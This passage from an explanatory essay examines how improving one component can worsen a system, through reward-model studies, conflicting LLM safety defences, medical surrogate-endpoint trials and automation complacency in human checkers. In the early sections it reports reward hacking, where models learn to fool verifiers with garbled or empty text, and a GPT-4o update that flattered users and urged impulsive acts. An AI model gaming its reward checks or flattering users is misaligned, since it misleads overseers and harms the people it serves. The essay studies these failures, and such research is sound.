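where π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 but a probability of only 0.01, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training therefore pushes the best answer up at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre one at 0.37, about 26 times as fast, and the language model can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, training pushes it down and the best answer up.

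Shang and colleagues then trained four real language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Adjusting the accuracy score to ignore harmless mistakes usually raised the correlation, but it often remained weak.

### When training finds the mistakes

The clearest case of a better scorer producing a worse model comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers, programs that check a language model's answers against known solutions during training. Rule-based verifiers hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but they reject some correct ones written in an unexpected form. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers the rules rejected.

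This raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning the small verifier then raised the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. Yet the model trained with the improved verifier scored only 55.6, losing most of the gain.

The cause was reward hacking. A verifier is tested on a fixed set of model-written answers, but training keeps shifting a language model's answers towards whatever earns a reward. A mistake on one strange answer in a million barely affects the verifier's test score, but a language model that comes across that answer can learn to produce it again and again. The improved verifier made fewer mistakes on the test but was easier to fool. Huang and colleagues could use empty characters or garbled text to trick verifiers that wrote out their reasoning,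 while verifiers that gave only a verdict were much harder to trick. Training with one of the verdict-only verifiers showed no sign of reward hacking.

More accurate reward models often improve training. In simulated robot tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well the robot learned. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models for language models, roughly identified the reward models that gave poor training results. Above about 50 out of 100, though, a higher score made little difference, and results dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model had different origins. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three tests of how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. The tests' rankings had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 with training results. A high score is therefore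 a reasonable basis for trying a reward model, but the language model it trains still needs to be tested.

Almost all of this research measures the quality of answers, not harm. A case more relevant to safety occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release.

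OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had "looked beneficial individually". One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment removing the changes one at a time, so the combination is a plausible but unproven cause.

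## Safety training that weakens earlier safety training

Each model in a pipeline has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so developers can replace one model without changing the others. But developers often train several protections into the same weights. They might train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, release it, and later train it to forget someone's personal data. The later training can alter weights that the refusals relied on, so the condition that everything else stays the same no longer holds.

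Later training can weaken a model's protections even if it has nothing to do with safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on harmless examples can do this. One proposed reason, described in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which later training can easily change. The damage can build up over several updates, but according to *SafeAnchor* (2026), existing methods of preventing it were designed for only one. An update that adds a new protection can do the same damage, although developers may have less reason to suspect it.

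### Conflicts in image classifiers

Researchers found side effects like these in image classifiers before they studied them in language models. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. All six made it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on hospital records, an attacker could learn who had been a patient.

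These defences train a model to keep its answer the same when someone slightly alters a training example, which gives each example more influence over the model. One ordinary classifier correctly classified 100% of its training pictures and 95% of new ones, while a defended classifier managed 99% and 87%. The wider gap helps an attacker tell which pictures were used in training. On three sets of pictures, the defences increased the attacker's advantage over guessing to as much as 2, 3.5 and 4.5 times its original size.

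Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) reviewed many such side effects in *SoK* and suggested that they arise because defences change how much a model memorises and how well it copes with new data. For example, developers can remove unusual records from the training data to guard against tampering. This also protects the people those records describe, because models tend to memorise unusual records. But the retrained model then memorises other records, which become easier to identify. They also listed 14 unstudied combinations of a defence and a risk. *Amulet* (2025) is a software library for testing such combinations.

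In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) then asked when developers can safely combine two defences in one model. A later defence can overwrite the changes an earlier one made, or remove a weakness the earlier one relied on. For example, an owner can watermark a model by training it to mislabel a few secret pictures, which helps prove theft if someone copies the model. The watermark works only because the model can learn a hidden rule from a few odd examples, and training against adversarial examples can suppress that rule.

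A checklist based on these two causes predicted which of 30 unstudied combinations would conflict. It was 86% accurate, with conflicting and compatible combinations weighted equally. A simpler rule, that defences conflict only if developers apply them at the same stage of building a model, scored 36%.

### Six defences in both orders

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, looked for such conflicts in language models, using two defences for each of three risks.

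When used for safety, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the numbers that represent a harmful request and trains the model to respond safely despite the change.

For privacy, the researchers used two unlearning methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the model less likely to give the answers it should forget. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes those answers.

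To improve fairness, a method called Unbias makes a model unlearn stereotypes while keeping statements that contradict them. Task-vector editing (TV) trains a copy of the model to be more biased, calculates how the copy's weights changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original model's weights.

The researchers applied these defences to six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights each. They first taught each model facts about invented authors, to be removed later. They then tried every ordered pair of defences aimed at different risks, which gave 24 pairs per model and 144 in all.

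All three risk scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The safety score is the share of 404 dangerous requests that the model answers harmfully. The privacy score measures how much of the answers about the authors the model can still reproduce. The bias score measures how far the model is from preferring stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences equally often.

To find out how much protection a later defence removes, take the risk that the earlier defence was meant to reduce. Write S_0 for its score before either defence, S_1 for its score after the earlier defence, and S_2 for its score after both. Then

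regression rate = (S_2 − S_1) / (S_0 − S_1).

The rate is 0 if the model keeps all the protection it had gained, and 1 if the risk returns to its original level. A negative rate means the later defence reduced the earlier risk even further.

In the smaller Gemma model, DPO cut harmful answers from 56.9% to 40.5%. NPO then lowered the privacy score from 0.976 to 0.051, as intended, but harmful answers rose to 51.9%. The regression rate was (0.519 − 0.405) / (0.569 − 0.405), or about 0.70, so making the model forget the authors undid about 70% of the safety gain.

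With the order reversed, DPO did not bring back any of the forgotten information, and the regression rate was 0. But NPO alone had raised the share of harmful answers from 56.9% to 80.8%, and DPO lowered it only to 60.8%. The model therefore gave more harmful answers than it had with no defences, and more than in the order with a regression rate of 0.70. The regression rate doesn't reflect this because it measures only the risk that the earlier defence targets.

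### How many conflicts were reversals

In 57 of the 144 pairs, the later defence reduced the risk it targeted while the earlier defence became less effective. In 81 others, the later defence further reduced the risk that the earlier one targeted, and in the remaining six it made no difference to that risk. Most models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so the conflicts don't seem to come from general damage to the models.

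In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the later defence undid less than 5% of the earlier gain. Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once, so another run might turn some of these small losses into gains. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the losses when CAT followed either fairness defence, because bias rose again in all 12 cases and CAT undid 19% to 72% of the earlier improvement.

Results from one model may not apply to another, even in the same family. NPO after DPO reduced harmful answers from 26.7% to 14.4% in the larger Gemma model but increased them in the smaller one. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a model many times larger would behave.

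A conflict also doesn't necessarily make a model less safe overall, because one risk falls while another rises. When NPO followed DPO in the smaller Gemma model, the safety score worsened by 0.114 and the privacy score improved by 0.925 (lower is better for both). The model became less safe overall only if a rise in the safety score is more than about eight times as harmful as an equal rise in the privacy score. That could be true if the harmful answers would help someone commit a serious crime and the private data is trivial, but it probably isn't if the data is medical records.

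The larger Qwen model is a stronger candidate for a reversal. CAT reduced its harmful answers from 68.1% to 0.6%, but TV then raised them to 28.7%, almost 50 times as many. The bias score fell by 0.269, slightly less than the safety score rose (lower is better on both). This was a reversal if a point of harmful answers matters at least as much as a point of bias. Yet the regression rate was only 0.42, because CAT had already removed so much risk.

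### Pushing the model back

Meng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. They treated the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, for example, as a direction associated with the safety risk. They could then measure how far each defence moved the activations along that direction.

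As a simplified example, imagine a model that refuses a request whenever an internal caution signal is above 5. Safety training raises the signal for a dangerous request from 3 to 7, so the model refuses. Unlearning later lowers the signal to 4, and the model complies again. If a is the shift that the earlier defence causes and b is the shift that the later one causes, the researchers' measure of compatibility is

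Σ(a·b) / Σa²,

added up over many inputs. For this single request it is 4 × (−3) / 16 = −0.75. A negative value means that the later defence pushed the activations back towards where they started.

The researchers calculated this for 11 pairs. The value was negative in all eight pairs where the earlier defence had weakened, and positive in the other three. They also found that cancelling the earlier defence's shift in certain layers of the network increased the risk, which suggests that the shifts provide some of the protection.

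However, the size of the value poorly predicted how much protection a model lost. It was only −0.05 for the Gemma pair that lost 70% of its safety gain, but −1.69 for a Llama pair that lost 31%. Pushing back along this one direction therefore probably explains only part of the loss.

It still suggested a repair. The researchers changed the later training to penalise any movement of the activations back against the earlier shift. In six conflicting pairs, this brought the regression rate to zero or below, while the later defence kept at least about 97% of its effect. In the smaller Gemma model, NPO no longer increased harmful answers, and it lowered the privacy score by 0.896, compared with 0.925 without the penalty.

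The penalty was compared only with training that did nothing to preserve the earlier defence, so it is unclear whether the penalty works better than replay, a simpler remedy in which developers mix examples from earlier training into the later training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* studies replay.

### Side effects that a weak test misses

A single round of training can also increase a risk that it was not meant to affect, as NPO did in the smaller Gemma model. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (*More RLHF, More Trust?*, 2024) trained four models on data about which answers people preferred, meant to make models helpful and harmless. The models became better at recognising immoral acts, missing about 40% of them instead of 57%. But on average their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, and they revealed 12% more of the information users had asked them to keep private. Li and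 colleagues suggest that the training made the models more likely to agree with users and do what they asked.

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that shares some authors with "Defenses at Odds", measured such side effects more widely by comparing 32 defended models with their undefended originals. The researchers had trained 18 of the defended models themselves, and the developers of various defences had published the other 14.

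Of 166 comparisons on risks that the defence was not meant to reduce, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45. Increases only slightly outnumbered decreases among the models that the researchers had trained (42 to 37), but far outnumbered them among the published models (41 to 8). The published models differed in too many ways to tell why.

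A statistically significant change could still be small. In one model, for example, a privacy defence raised agreement with stereotypes from 41.5% to 42.4%. One of the nine measures counted refusals of harmless requests, which make a model less useful but not necessarily less safe. Each comparison used five test runs, which varied the random choices a model makes as it writes, so they could not show whether training the model again would produce the same side effect.

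Any further training might have raised these risks, even if it wasn't a defence. The researchers checked this in four cases by giving the original model a similar amount of training on school mathematics. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, but only by about a third as much as with the defence.

Researchers traced part of the problem to individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. When more active, some neurons reduced one risk but increased another. Keeping 52 to 165 of these neurons fixed during training removed at least 35% of the added risk in each of five cases, and the defences still met their targets. In one case the risk fell below its original level.

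Some side effects appeared only under a stronger test. One defence made a version of the language model Mistral unlearn harmful answers. Like the original, the defended model refused every direct request for private information. The researchers then showed both models some real names and email addresses and had them complete a sentence giving another person's address. The original produced the correct address 34% of the time, and the defended model 54%. A small Llama model given the same defence complied with 31% fewer direct requests for private information but gave away 13% more addresses.

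## Medical improvements that raised deaths

Some of the best evidence that improving one part of a system can kill people comes from medicine, because doctors can randomly assign thousands of patients to two treatments and count the deaths. In several large trials, a treatment improved the measurement doctors were targeting but increased deaths.

That measurement was a surrogate, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Blood pressure stands in for strokes, for example, and the number of tumours found in a trial of AI-assisted mammography stands in for deaths from cancer. Surrogates save time because a trial with a few hundred patients can show within weeks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, while a trial that counts strokes may need thousands of patients and several years.

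### How a better reading can go with more deaths

A treatment can affect deaths by changing the surrogate or in some other way:

total change in deaths = change through the surrogate + change by every other route.

A researcher who measures only a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, has to guess how many deaths the change in it prevents and learns nothing about deaths the drug causes in other ways. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure enough to prevent 10 deaths among 1,000 patients but also causes 15 deaths by damaging the liver. Five more patients would die than without the drug, even though every blood pressure reading looked good.

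An abnormal vital sign can also protect a patient. Bleeding from a stab or gunshot wound lowers blood pressure, and the lower pressure slows the bleeding. In a Houston trial that Bickell and colleagues published in 1994, 62% of patients with such wounds to the torso survived if they immediately received fluids to raise their blood pressure, compared with 70% if doctors waited until the operation to give fluids.

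Some readings are signs of disease rather than causes. Smokers with yellow fingers have a high risk of lung cancer, but bleaching their fingers would not reduce that risk. If a treatment changes only a sign, it has no benefit to outweigh its side effects, so even a rare side effect makes it harmful overall.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives in patients with few or no symptoms. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), these patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and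 had at least six extra beats an hour.

Every patient tried the drugs before the main comparison began. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains that the researchers then randomly assigned only those who had responded. They had therefore already shown that the treatment improved the surrogate in the patients they randomized.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

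Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on the placebo. Fainting, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning.

The trial's investigators did not know why the drugs killed people. The leading explanation now is that the drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In heart muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. The same drug could therefore prevent many harmless extra beats while causing a few fatal rhythms.

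The results for these two drugs did not show whether the drugs or the surrogate was at fault. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to find patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. In the longer phase, rhythm disturbances caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests with the drug and 42 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. All three drugs suppressed the extra beats and none saved lives, which counts against the whole strategy. It is still unclear whether the extra beats cause harm or are only a sign of a damaged heart.

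### Bigger breaths and better oxygen

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), the lungs become inflamed and partly fill with fluid, and most patients need a ventilator to breathe for them. In the 1990s doctors disagreed about how much air each breath should contain. The ARDS Network (2003), a group of American researchers, describes two approaches. The traditional one used large breaths, which made it easier to keep oxygen and carbon dioxide at good levels and the patient comfortable. Other doctors preferred small breaths, because experiments suggested that large ones overstretch the lungs.

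The network's trial, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), randomly assigned 861 patients to start with breaths of 12 or 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight. For someone with a predicted weight of 70 kilograms, that is 840 or 420 millilitres. The small-breath group also had a lower limit on the pressure in the lungs.

Patients ventilated with large breaths had better oxygen levels on the first and third days than those ventilated with small breaths, although the advantage had gone by the seventh. But 39.8% of the large-breath group died, compared with 31.0% of the small-breath group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

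Large breaths can improve oxygen levels and injure the lungs at the same time. Flooded parts of the lungs take in little air, so most of each breath goes into the rest. If only a third of the lungs can fill, a breath of 12 millilitres per kilogram stretches that third as much as a breath of 36 millilitres per kilogram would stretch healthy lungs.

The oxygen reading does contain information about the patient's condition, but a doctor who turns up the ventilator to improve the reading makes it less informative. According to *Prognostic factors in the acute respiratory distress syndrome*, several studies found that oxygenation at the start of the illness did not independently predict death, possibly because it depends so much on the ventilator's settings. When researchers measured 452 patients on standard settings, the reading separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones much better.

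In 2002 the US government's research-protection office asked why no group in the trial had received breaths of intermediate size, which many doctors used. The ARDS Network replied that it had set out to compare two rival approaches, not to find the best volume, and that an intermediate volume was very unlikely to be safer than both. Because the trial tested only 6 and 12 ml/kg, it is strong evidence that 12 was more dangerous than 6, but it cannot show that 6 is better than 9.

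Later analyses of several trials suggested that the best guide to a safe volume is how much each breath raises the pressure in the lungs. That rise depends on how much of the lung still works, so the same volume per kilogram could be safe for one patient and too much for another.

### Lower blood sugar in diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes have high blood sugar. Doctors track it with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reported the ACCORD trial, which tested whether bringing HbA1c close to normal would prevent heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease.

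The 10,251 patients had diabetes and heart disease or a high risk of it. The researchers randomly assigned them to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, or standard treatment, which aimed for between 7% and 7.9%. They stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years. By then, 257 patients in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group had died.

| | Intensive | Standard |
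|---|---|---|
| Typical HbA1c after one year | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Non-fatal stroke | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Death from heart or artery disease | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Death from any cause | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The death rate was 22% higher in the intensive group, even though its HbA1c was 1.1 points lower. Earlier studies had found that people with an HbA1c one point higher had a 12 to 14% higher risk of death, so if lowering HbA1c removed that risk, the death rate should have been about 13% lower. Non-fatal heart attacks, which are much more closely tied to death than a blood test is, also fell in the intensive group while deaths rose.

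Gerstein and colleagues looked at low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), weight gain and individual drugs, but found no clear explanation for the extra deaths. Low blood sugar can be fatal, and patients in the intensive group needed medical help for it three times as often, but the researchers identified it as a probable cause of only one death in each group.

NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a later analysis the extra risk of death appeared only among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7% despite the treatment. This suggests that the danger came from pushing hard to lower HbA1c in patients who did not respond, rather than from a near-normal HbA1c itself. However, those patients may have been sicker in ways that also made their blood sugar hard to control.

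Another reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusted for patients who switched treatment and reported that intensive treatment reduced deaths. That result depends on a statistical model of why patients switched. The original comparison doesn't need such a model, because the groups differed only by chance at the start, and it measures what happens in practice when doctors adopt the intensive target.

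Two other large trials of intensive treatment, ADVANCE and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial, found no increase in deaths, so ACCORD does not show that lower blood sugar is always dangerous. The *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* report that getting HbA1c below 7% reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. Doing so soon after diagnosis also seems to reduce heart disease in the long run. HbA1c therefore predicts some outcomes well, but in ACCORD it predicted survival poorly.

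### Tight control in intensive care

Critically ill people often have high blood sugar even if they do not have diabetes, and those with very high levels are more likely to die. In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that using insulin to lower blood sugar to normal saved lives. Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR* notes that most patients in that trial had undergone surgery, and that the same hospital did not find the benefit among medical patients in 2006. By then, many professional organisations had recommended tight control of blood sugar.

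*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported a larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, with 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals. The intensive group had a target of 81 to 108 milligrams of sugar per decilitre of blood and averaged 115. The conventional group had a target of 180 or less and averaged 144. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients in the intensive group had died (27.5%), compared with 751 of 3,012 in the conventional group (24.9%), which is one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively.

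Severe hypoglycaemia affected 206 patients in the intensive group and 15 in the other. It could account for all 78 extra deaths only if it killed about two in five of the 191 additional patients who had it. That rate seems high, although milder episodes may also have done harm.

*Hypoglycemia and risk of death in critically ill patients*, which analysed the same trial, found that patients with hypoglycaemia were more likely to die, especially if it happened on more than one day. But severe hypoglycaemia was also associated with an almost fourfold risk of death in patients who were not receiving insulin. Their low blood sugar could not have come from insulin treatment and was probably a sign of how ill they were. Hypoglycaemia may therefore both contribute to death and be a symptom of fatal illness, and the trial could not separate the two.

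Finfer and colleagues warned that treating a risk factor can have "profound effects beyond its effect on the risk factor". A Belgian trial that Gunst and colleagues published in 2023 supports this view. It used a computer program to choose insulin doses, which kept severe hypoglycaemia rare. Among 9,230 patients, tight control neither reduced deaths nor clearly increased them. The harm in NICE-SUGAR may therefore have come from how doctors lowered blood sugar, but lowering it still didn't improve survival in the Belgian trial.

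### A computer system for ordering treatment

When hospitals change how people work, they can also improve one measure of safety but overlook others. Many have replaced handwritten prescriptions with computerised ordering, partly to prevent mistakes such as misread doses. Across 12 observational studies, prescribing errors became significantly less common, but neither injuries from drugs nor deaths fell significantly.

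Deaths rose at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh after it introduced a computer system for entering doctors' orders. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children who arrived from other hospitals for specialist care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. After adjusting for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high under the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

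The hospital had installed the system in six days and changed much else at the same time. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues list the changes in a 2006 letter, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*. Staff could no longer send orders before a child had arrived and registered, so they could not prepare drugs while the ambulance was on its way. The hospital moved drug dispensing from a nearby pharmacy to a central one. Doctors spent more time away from the nurses while entering orders, and several people's roles changed. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) adds that giving drugs took longer through the system.

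A delay of a few minutes matters less than a wrong dose for most patients, but it could matter more for a child in shock. Software that made prescriptions more accurate could therefore have caused deaths by slowing treatment, and a count of prescribing errors would not have revealed this. Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, argued in *Study implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* that introducing such programs requires quality control, as medicines do.

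*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006), however, found no increase in deaths in a children's intensive care unit in Seattle. According to a summary of the same title on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the Seattle hospital had learned from the problems in Pittsburgh. It prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without the computer, and encouraged doctors and nurses to talk face to face.

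Deaths fell at Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital after it introduced computerized physician order entry (CPOE). Researchers compared about 80,000 hospital stays before the system with 17,000 after it and found that the adjusted monthly death rate was 20% lower, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 40%. But the hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) says other efforts to improve care may have contributed. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* reports that the death rate had already fallen after the hospital introduced rapid response teams in 2005.

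### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

These hospitals compared one period with another instead of choosing at random which patients' doctors would use the new system, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the result.

The mix of patients may change. Suppose 10% of the children arriving at a hospital are very ill, with a 20% risk of death, and the rest have a 1% risk. The overall death rate is 2.9%. If the share of very ill children rises to 25%, the death rate rises to 5.75%, even with the same care. Children's illnesses vary with the seasons, and five months cannot cover every season.

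Adjusting for the differences researchers have recorded sometimes changes the result. In *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome*, a study of critically ill adults, hospital mortality fell from 38.7% to 35.5% after the system was introduced. After adjustment, the odds of death were the same in both periods.

However, adjustment cannot separate the effects of changes that happen together. All the Pittsburgh children who arrived after the change had both the new software and the distant pharmacy, so it is impossible to tell from their deaths which one did harm. The same problem affects the favourable results from Stanford. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, a collection of seven experts' views, Elkin, Gardner and Geissbuhler describe the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies as "almost non-comparable" because the systems and their introduction differed so much.

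The Pittsburgh deaths are consistent with a change in workflow having made care less safe, but they do not prove it. They show why a hospital should count deaths as well as prescribing errors, as Han and colleagues recommended. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* describes one hospital where staff noticed a rise in deaths, looked for the causes and reversed it.

### What makes a surrogate trustworthy

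Some surrogates, such as lower blood pressure, do predict who will benefit. In 2016, Ettehad and colleagues combined 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants and found that each 10-point reduction in systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) cut major heart and artery problems by about 20% and deaths by about 13%.

It is not enough that people with worse readings die more often, because that was also true of extra heartbeats and HbA1c. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter test. Once we know a patient's reading, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

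P(death | reading, treatment) = P(death | reading).

If this holds, the treatment has no effect by any other route. The drugs tested in CAST did not meet this condition. Patients taking them had fewer extra heartbeats than patients on the placebo, which should have lowered their risk, but they died more than twice as often.

Few treatments could pass such a strict test exactly, and a single trial is rarely large enough to confirm that one does. Researchers therefore also compare many randomised trials and fit a line:

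effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate.

The slope, b, is how much benefit usually comes with a given improvement in the surrogate. The constant, a, is the average effect on deaths by routes other than the surrogate. A surrogate is useful if the constant is close to zero and the trials lie close to the line, so that a treatment's effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts its effect on deaths.

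The link between lower LDL cholesterol and fewer deaths may not hold for a new kind of drug with different side effects. Statins lower LDL and reduce heart attacks and deaths. Torcetrapib, a different type of drug, lowered LDL by about 25% and greatly raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol. In a trial of about 15,000 patients that ended in 2006, 93 people taking torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which may explain part of the harm.

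A treatment's effects through other routes can also help patients. After ACCORD, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not unacceptably raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. One of the resulting trials tested empagliflozin, which lowered HbA1c by only about half a point, less than half the difference in ACCORD. Yet 5.7% of the patients taking it died, compared with 8.3% of those on a placebo. Ranking the two treatments by HbA1c would have favored the one in ACCORD, which increased deaths.

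The FDA still approves diabetes drugs based on HbA1c, and it publishes a list of the surrogates it accepts. For serious diseases, it can also grant accelerated approval if a drug improves a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and a 2022 change in the law lets the FDA require that these trials be under way before it approves the drug.

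The cancer drug umbralisib shows why later trials matter. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2021 because it shrank some patients' lymphomas. In a separate leukaemia trial, a drug combination containing umbralisib delayed the disease's growth, but longer follow-up suggested that more patients were dying on the combination than in the control group. The FDA withdrew its approval in 2022.

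## Checkers who check less when the component is better

In the driving simulation, the braking program worked the same way however good the driving software became. But people who check a machine's work learn how often it is right, and they may check it less as it improves.

Suppose a program makes mistakes in 10% of cases. Its user checks half the cases at random and catches every mistake in them, so mistakes get through in 5% of cases. A new version makes mistakes in only 6% of cases, but the user now checks only one case in ten, so mistakes get through in 5.4% of cases. Even if users stay just as careful, an update can do harm by making the program worse on cases where they have learned to trust it, since they may keep trusting it there.

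### When checking is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a simple mathematical model of how much people check. A recruiter decides whether to interview a candidate, who is suitable with probability p. A machine gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Suitable candidates tend to get high scores, with probability density a·s^(a−1), and unsuitable ones low scores, with density a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the machine's precision. If a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score doesn't help the recruiter. The larger a is, the better the scores separate suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

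From the score, the recruiter can work out the probability that the candidate is suitable:

P(suitable | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. Studying the candidate closely always reveals the truth but takes effort worth C, which is less than a half, so checking is worth 1 − C. The expected value of following the machine is the probability that the machine is right. The recruiter therefore checks only if the chance of a mistake without checking is greater than C, which happens when P(suitable | s) lies between C and 1 − C.

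Suppose that half the candidates are suitable and C is 0.2. The share of wrong decisions then works out at [1 + 4^(1/(a−1))]^(−a), which gives these results:

| Precision, a | Machine alone | Candidates checked | Recruiter and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% right | 100% | 100% right |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

With a worthless machine, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. As the machine improves, the recruiter skips more checks. At first this adds more mistakes than the machine's extra precision removes, so overall accuracy falls. Accuracy rises again when the machine becomes so good that the skipped checks hardly matter.

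When a goes from 1 to 2, four decisions in a hundred go wrong, but the recruiter in this example avoids 40 checks and comes out ahead, so checking less is a sensible choice rather than laziness. It becomes a safety problem when the mistakes harm someone else, such as a patient or a pedestrian.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that checking always finds the truth, which is why a worthless machine leads to perfect decisions. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that if checks were only fairly good, accuracy could still fall at first as the machine improves, though from a lower starting point. But if people's own judgement is poor, they lose little by skipping a check, and a better machine is much more likely to help.

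### Recruiters with better and worse advice

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their mathematical ability was known. The recruiters had to pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics, and they earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85%, or a "perfect" one that was always right. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 résumés, with feedback, before the 32 that counted. The analysis left out 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

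Each AI's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without an AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The ten-point score also reflects how confident the recruiters were in each decision.

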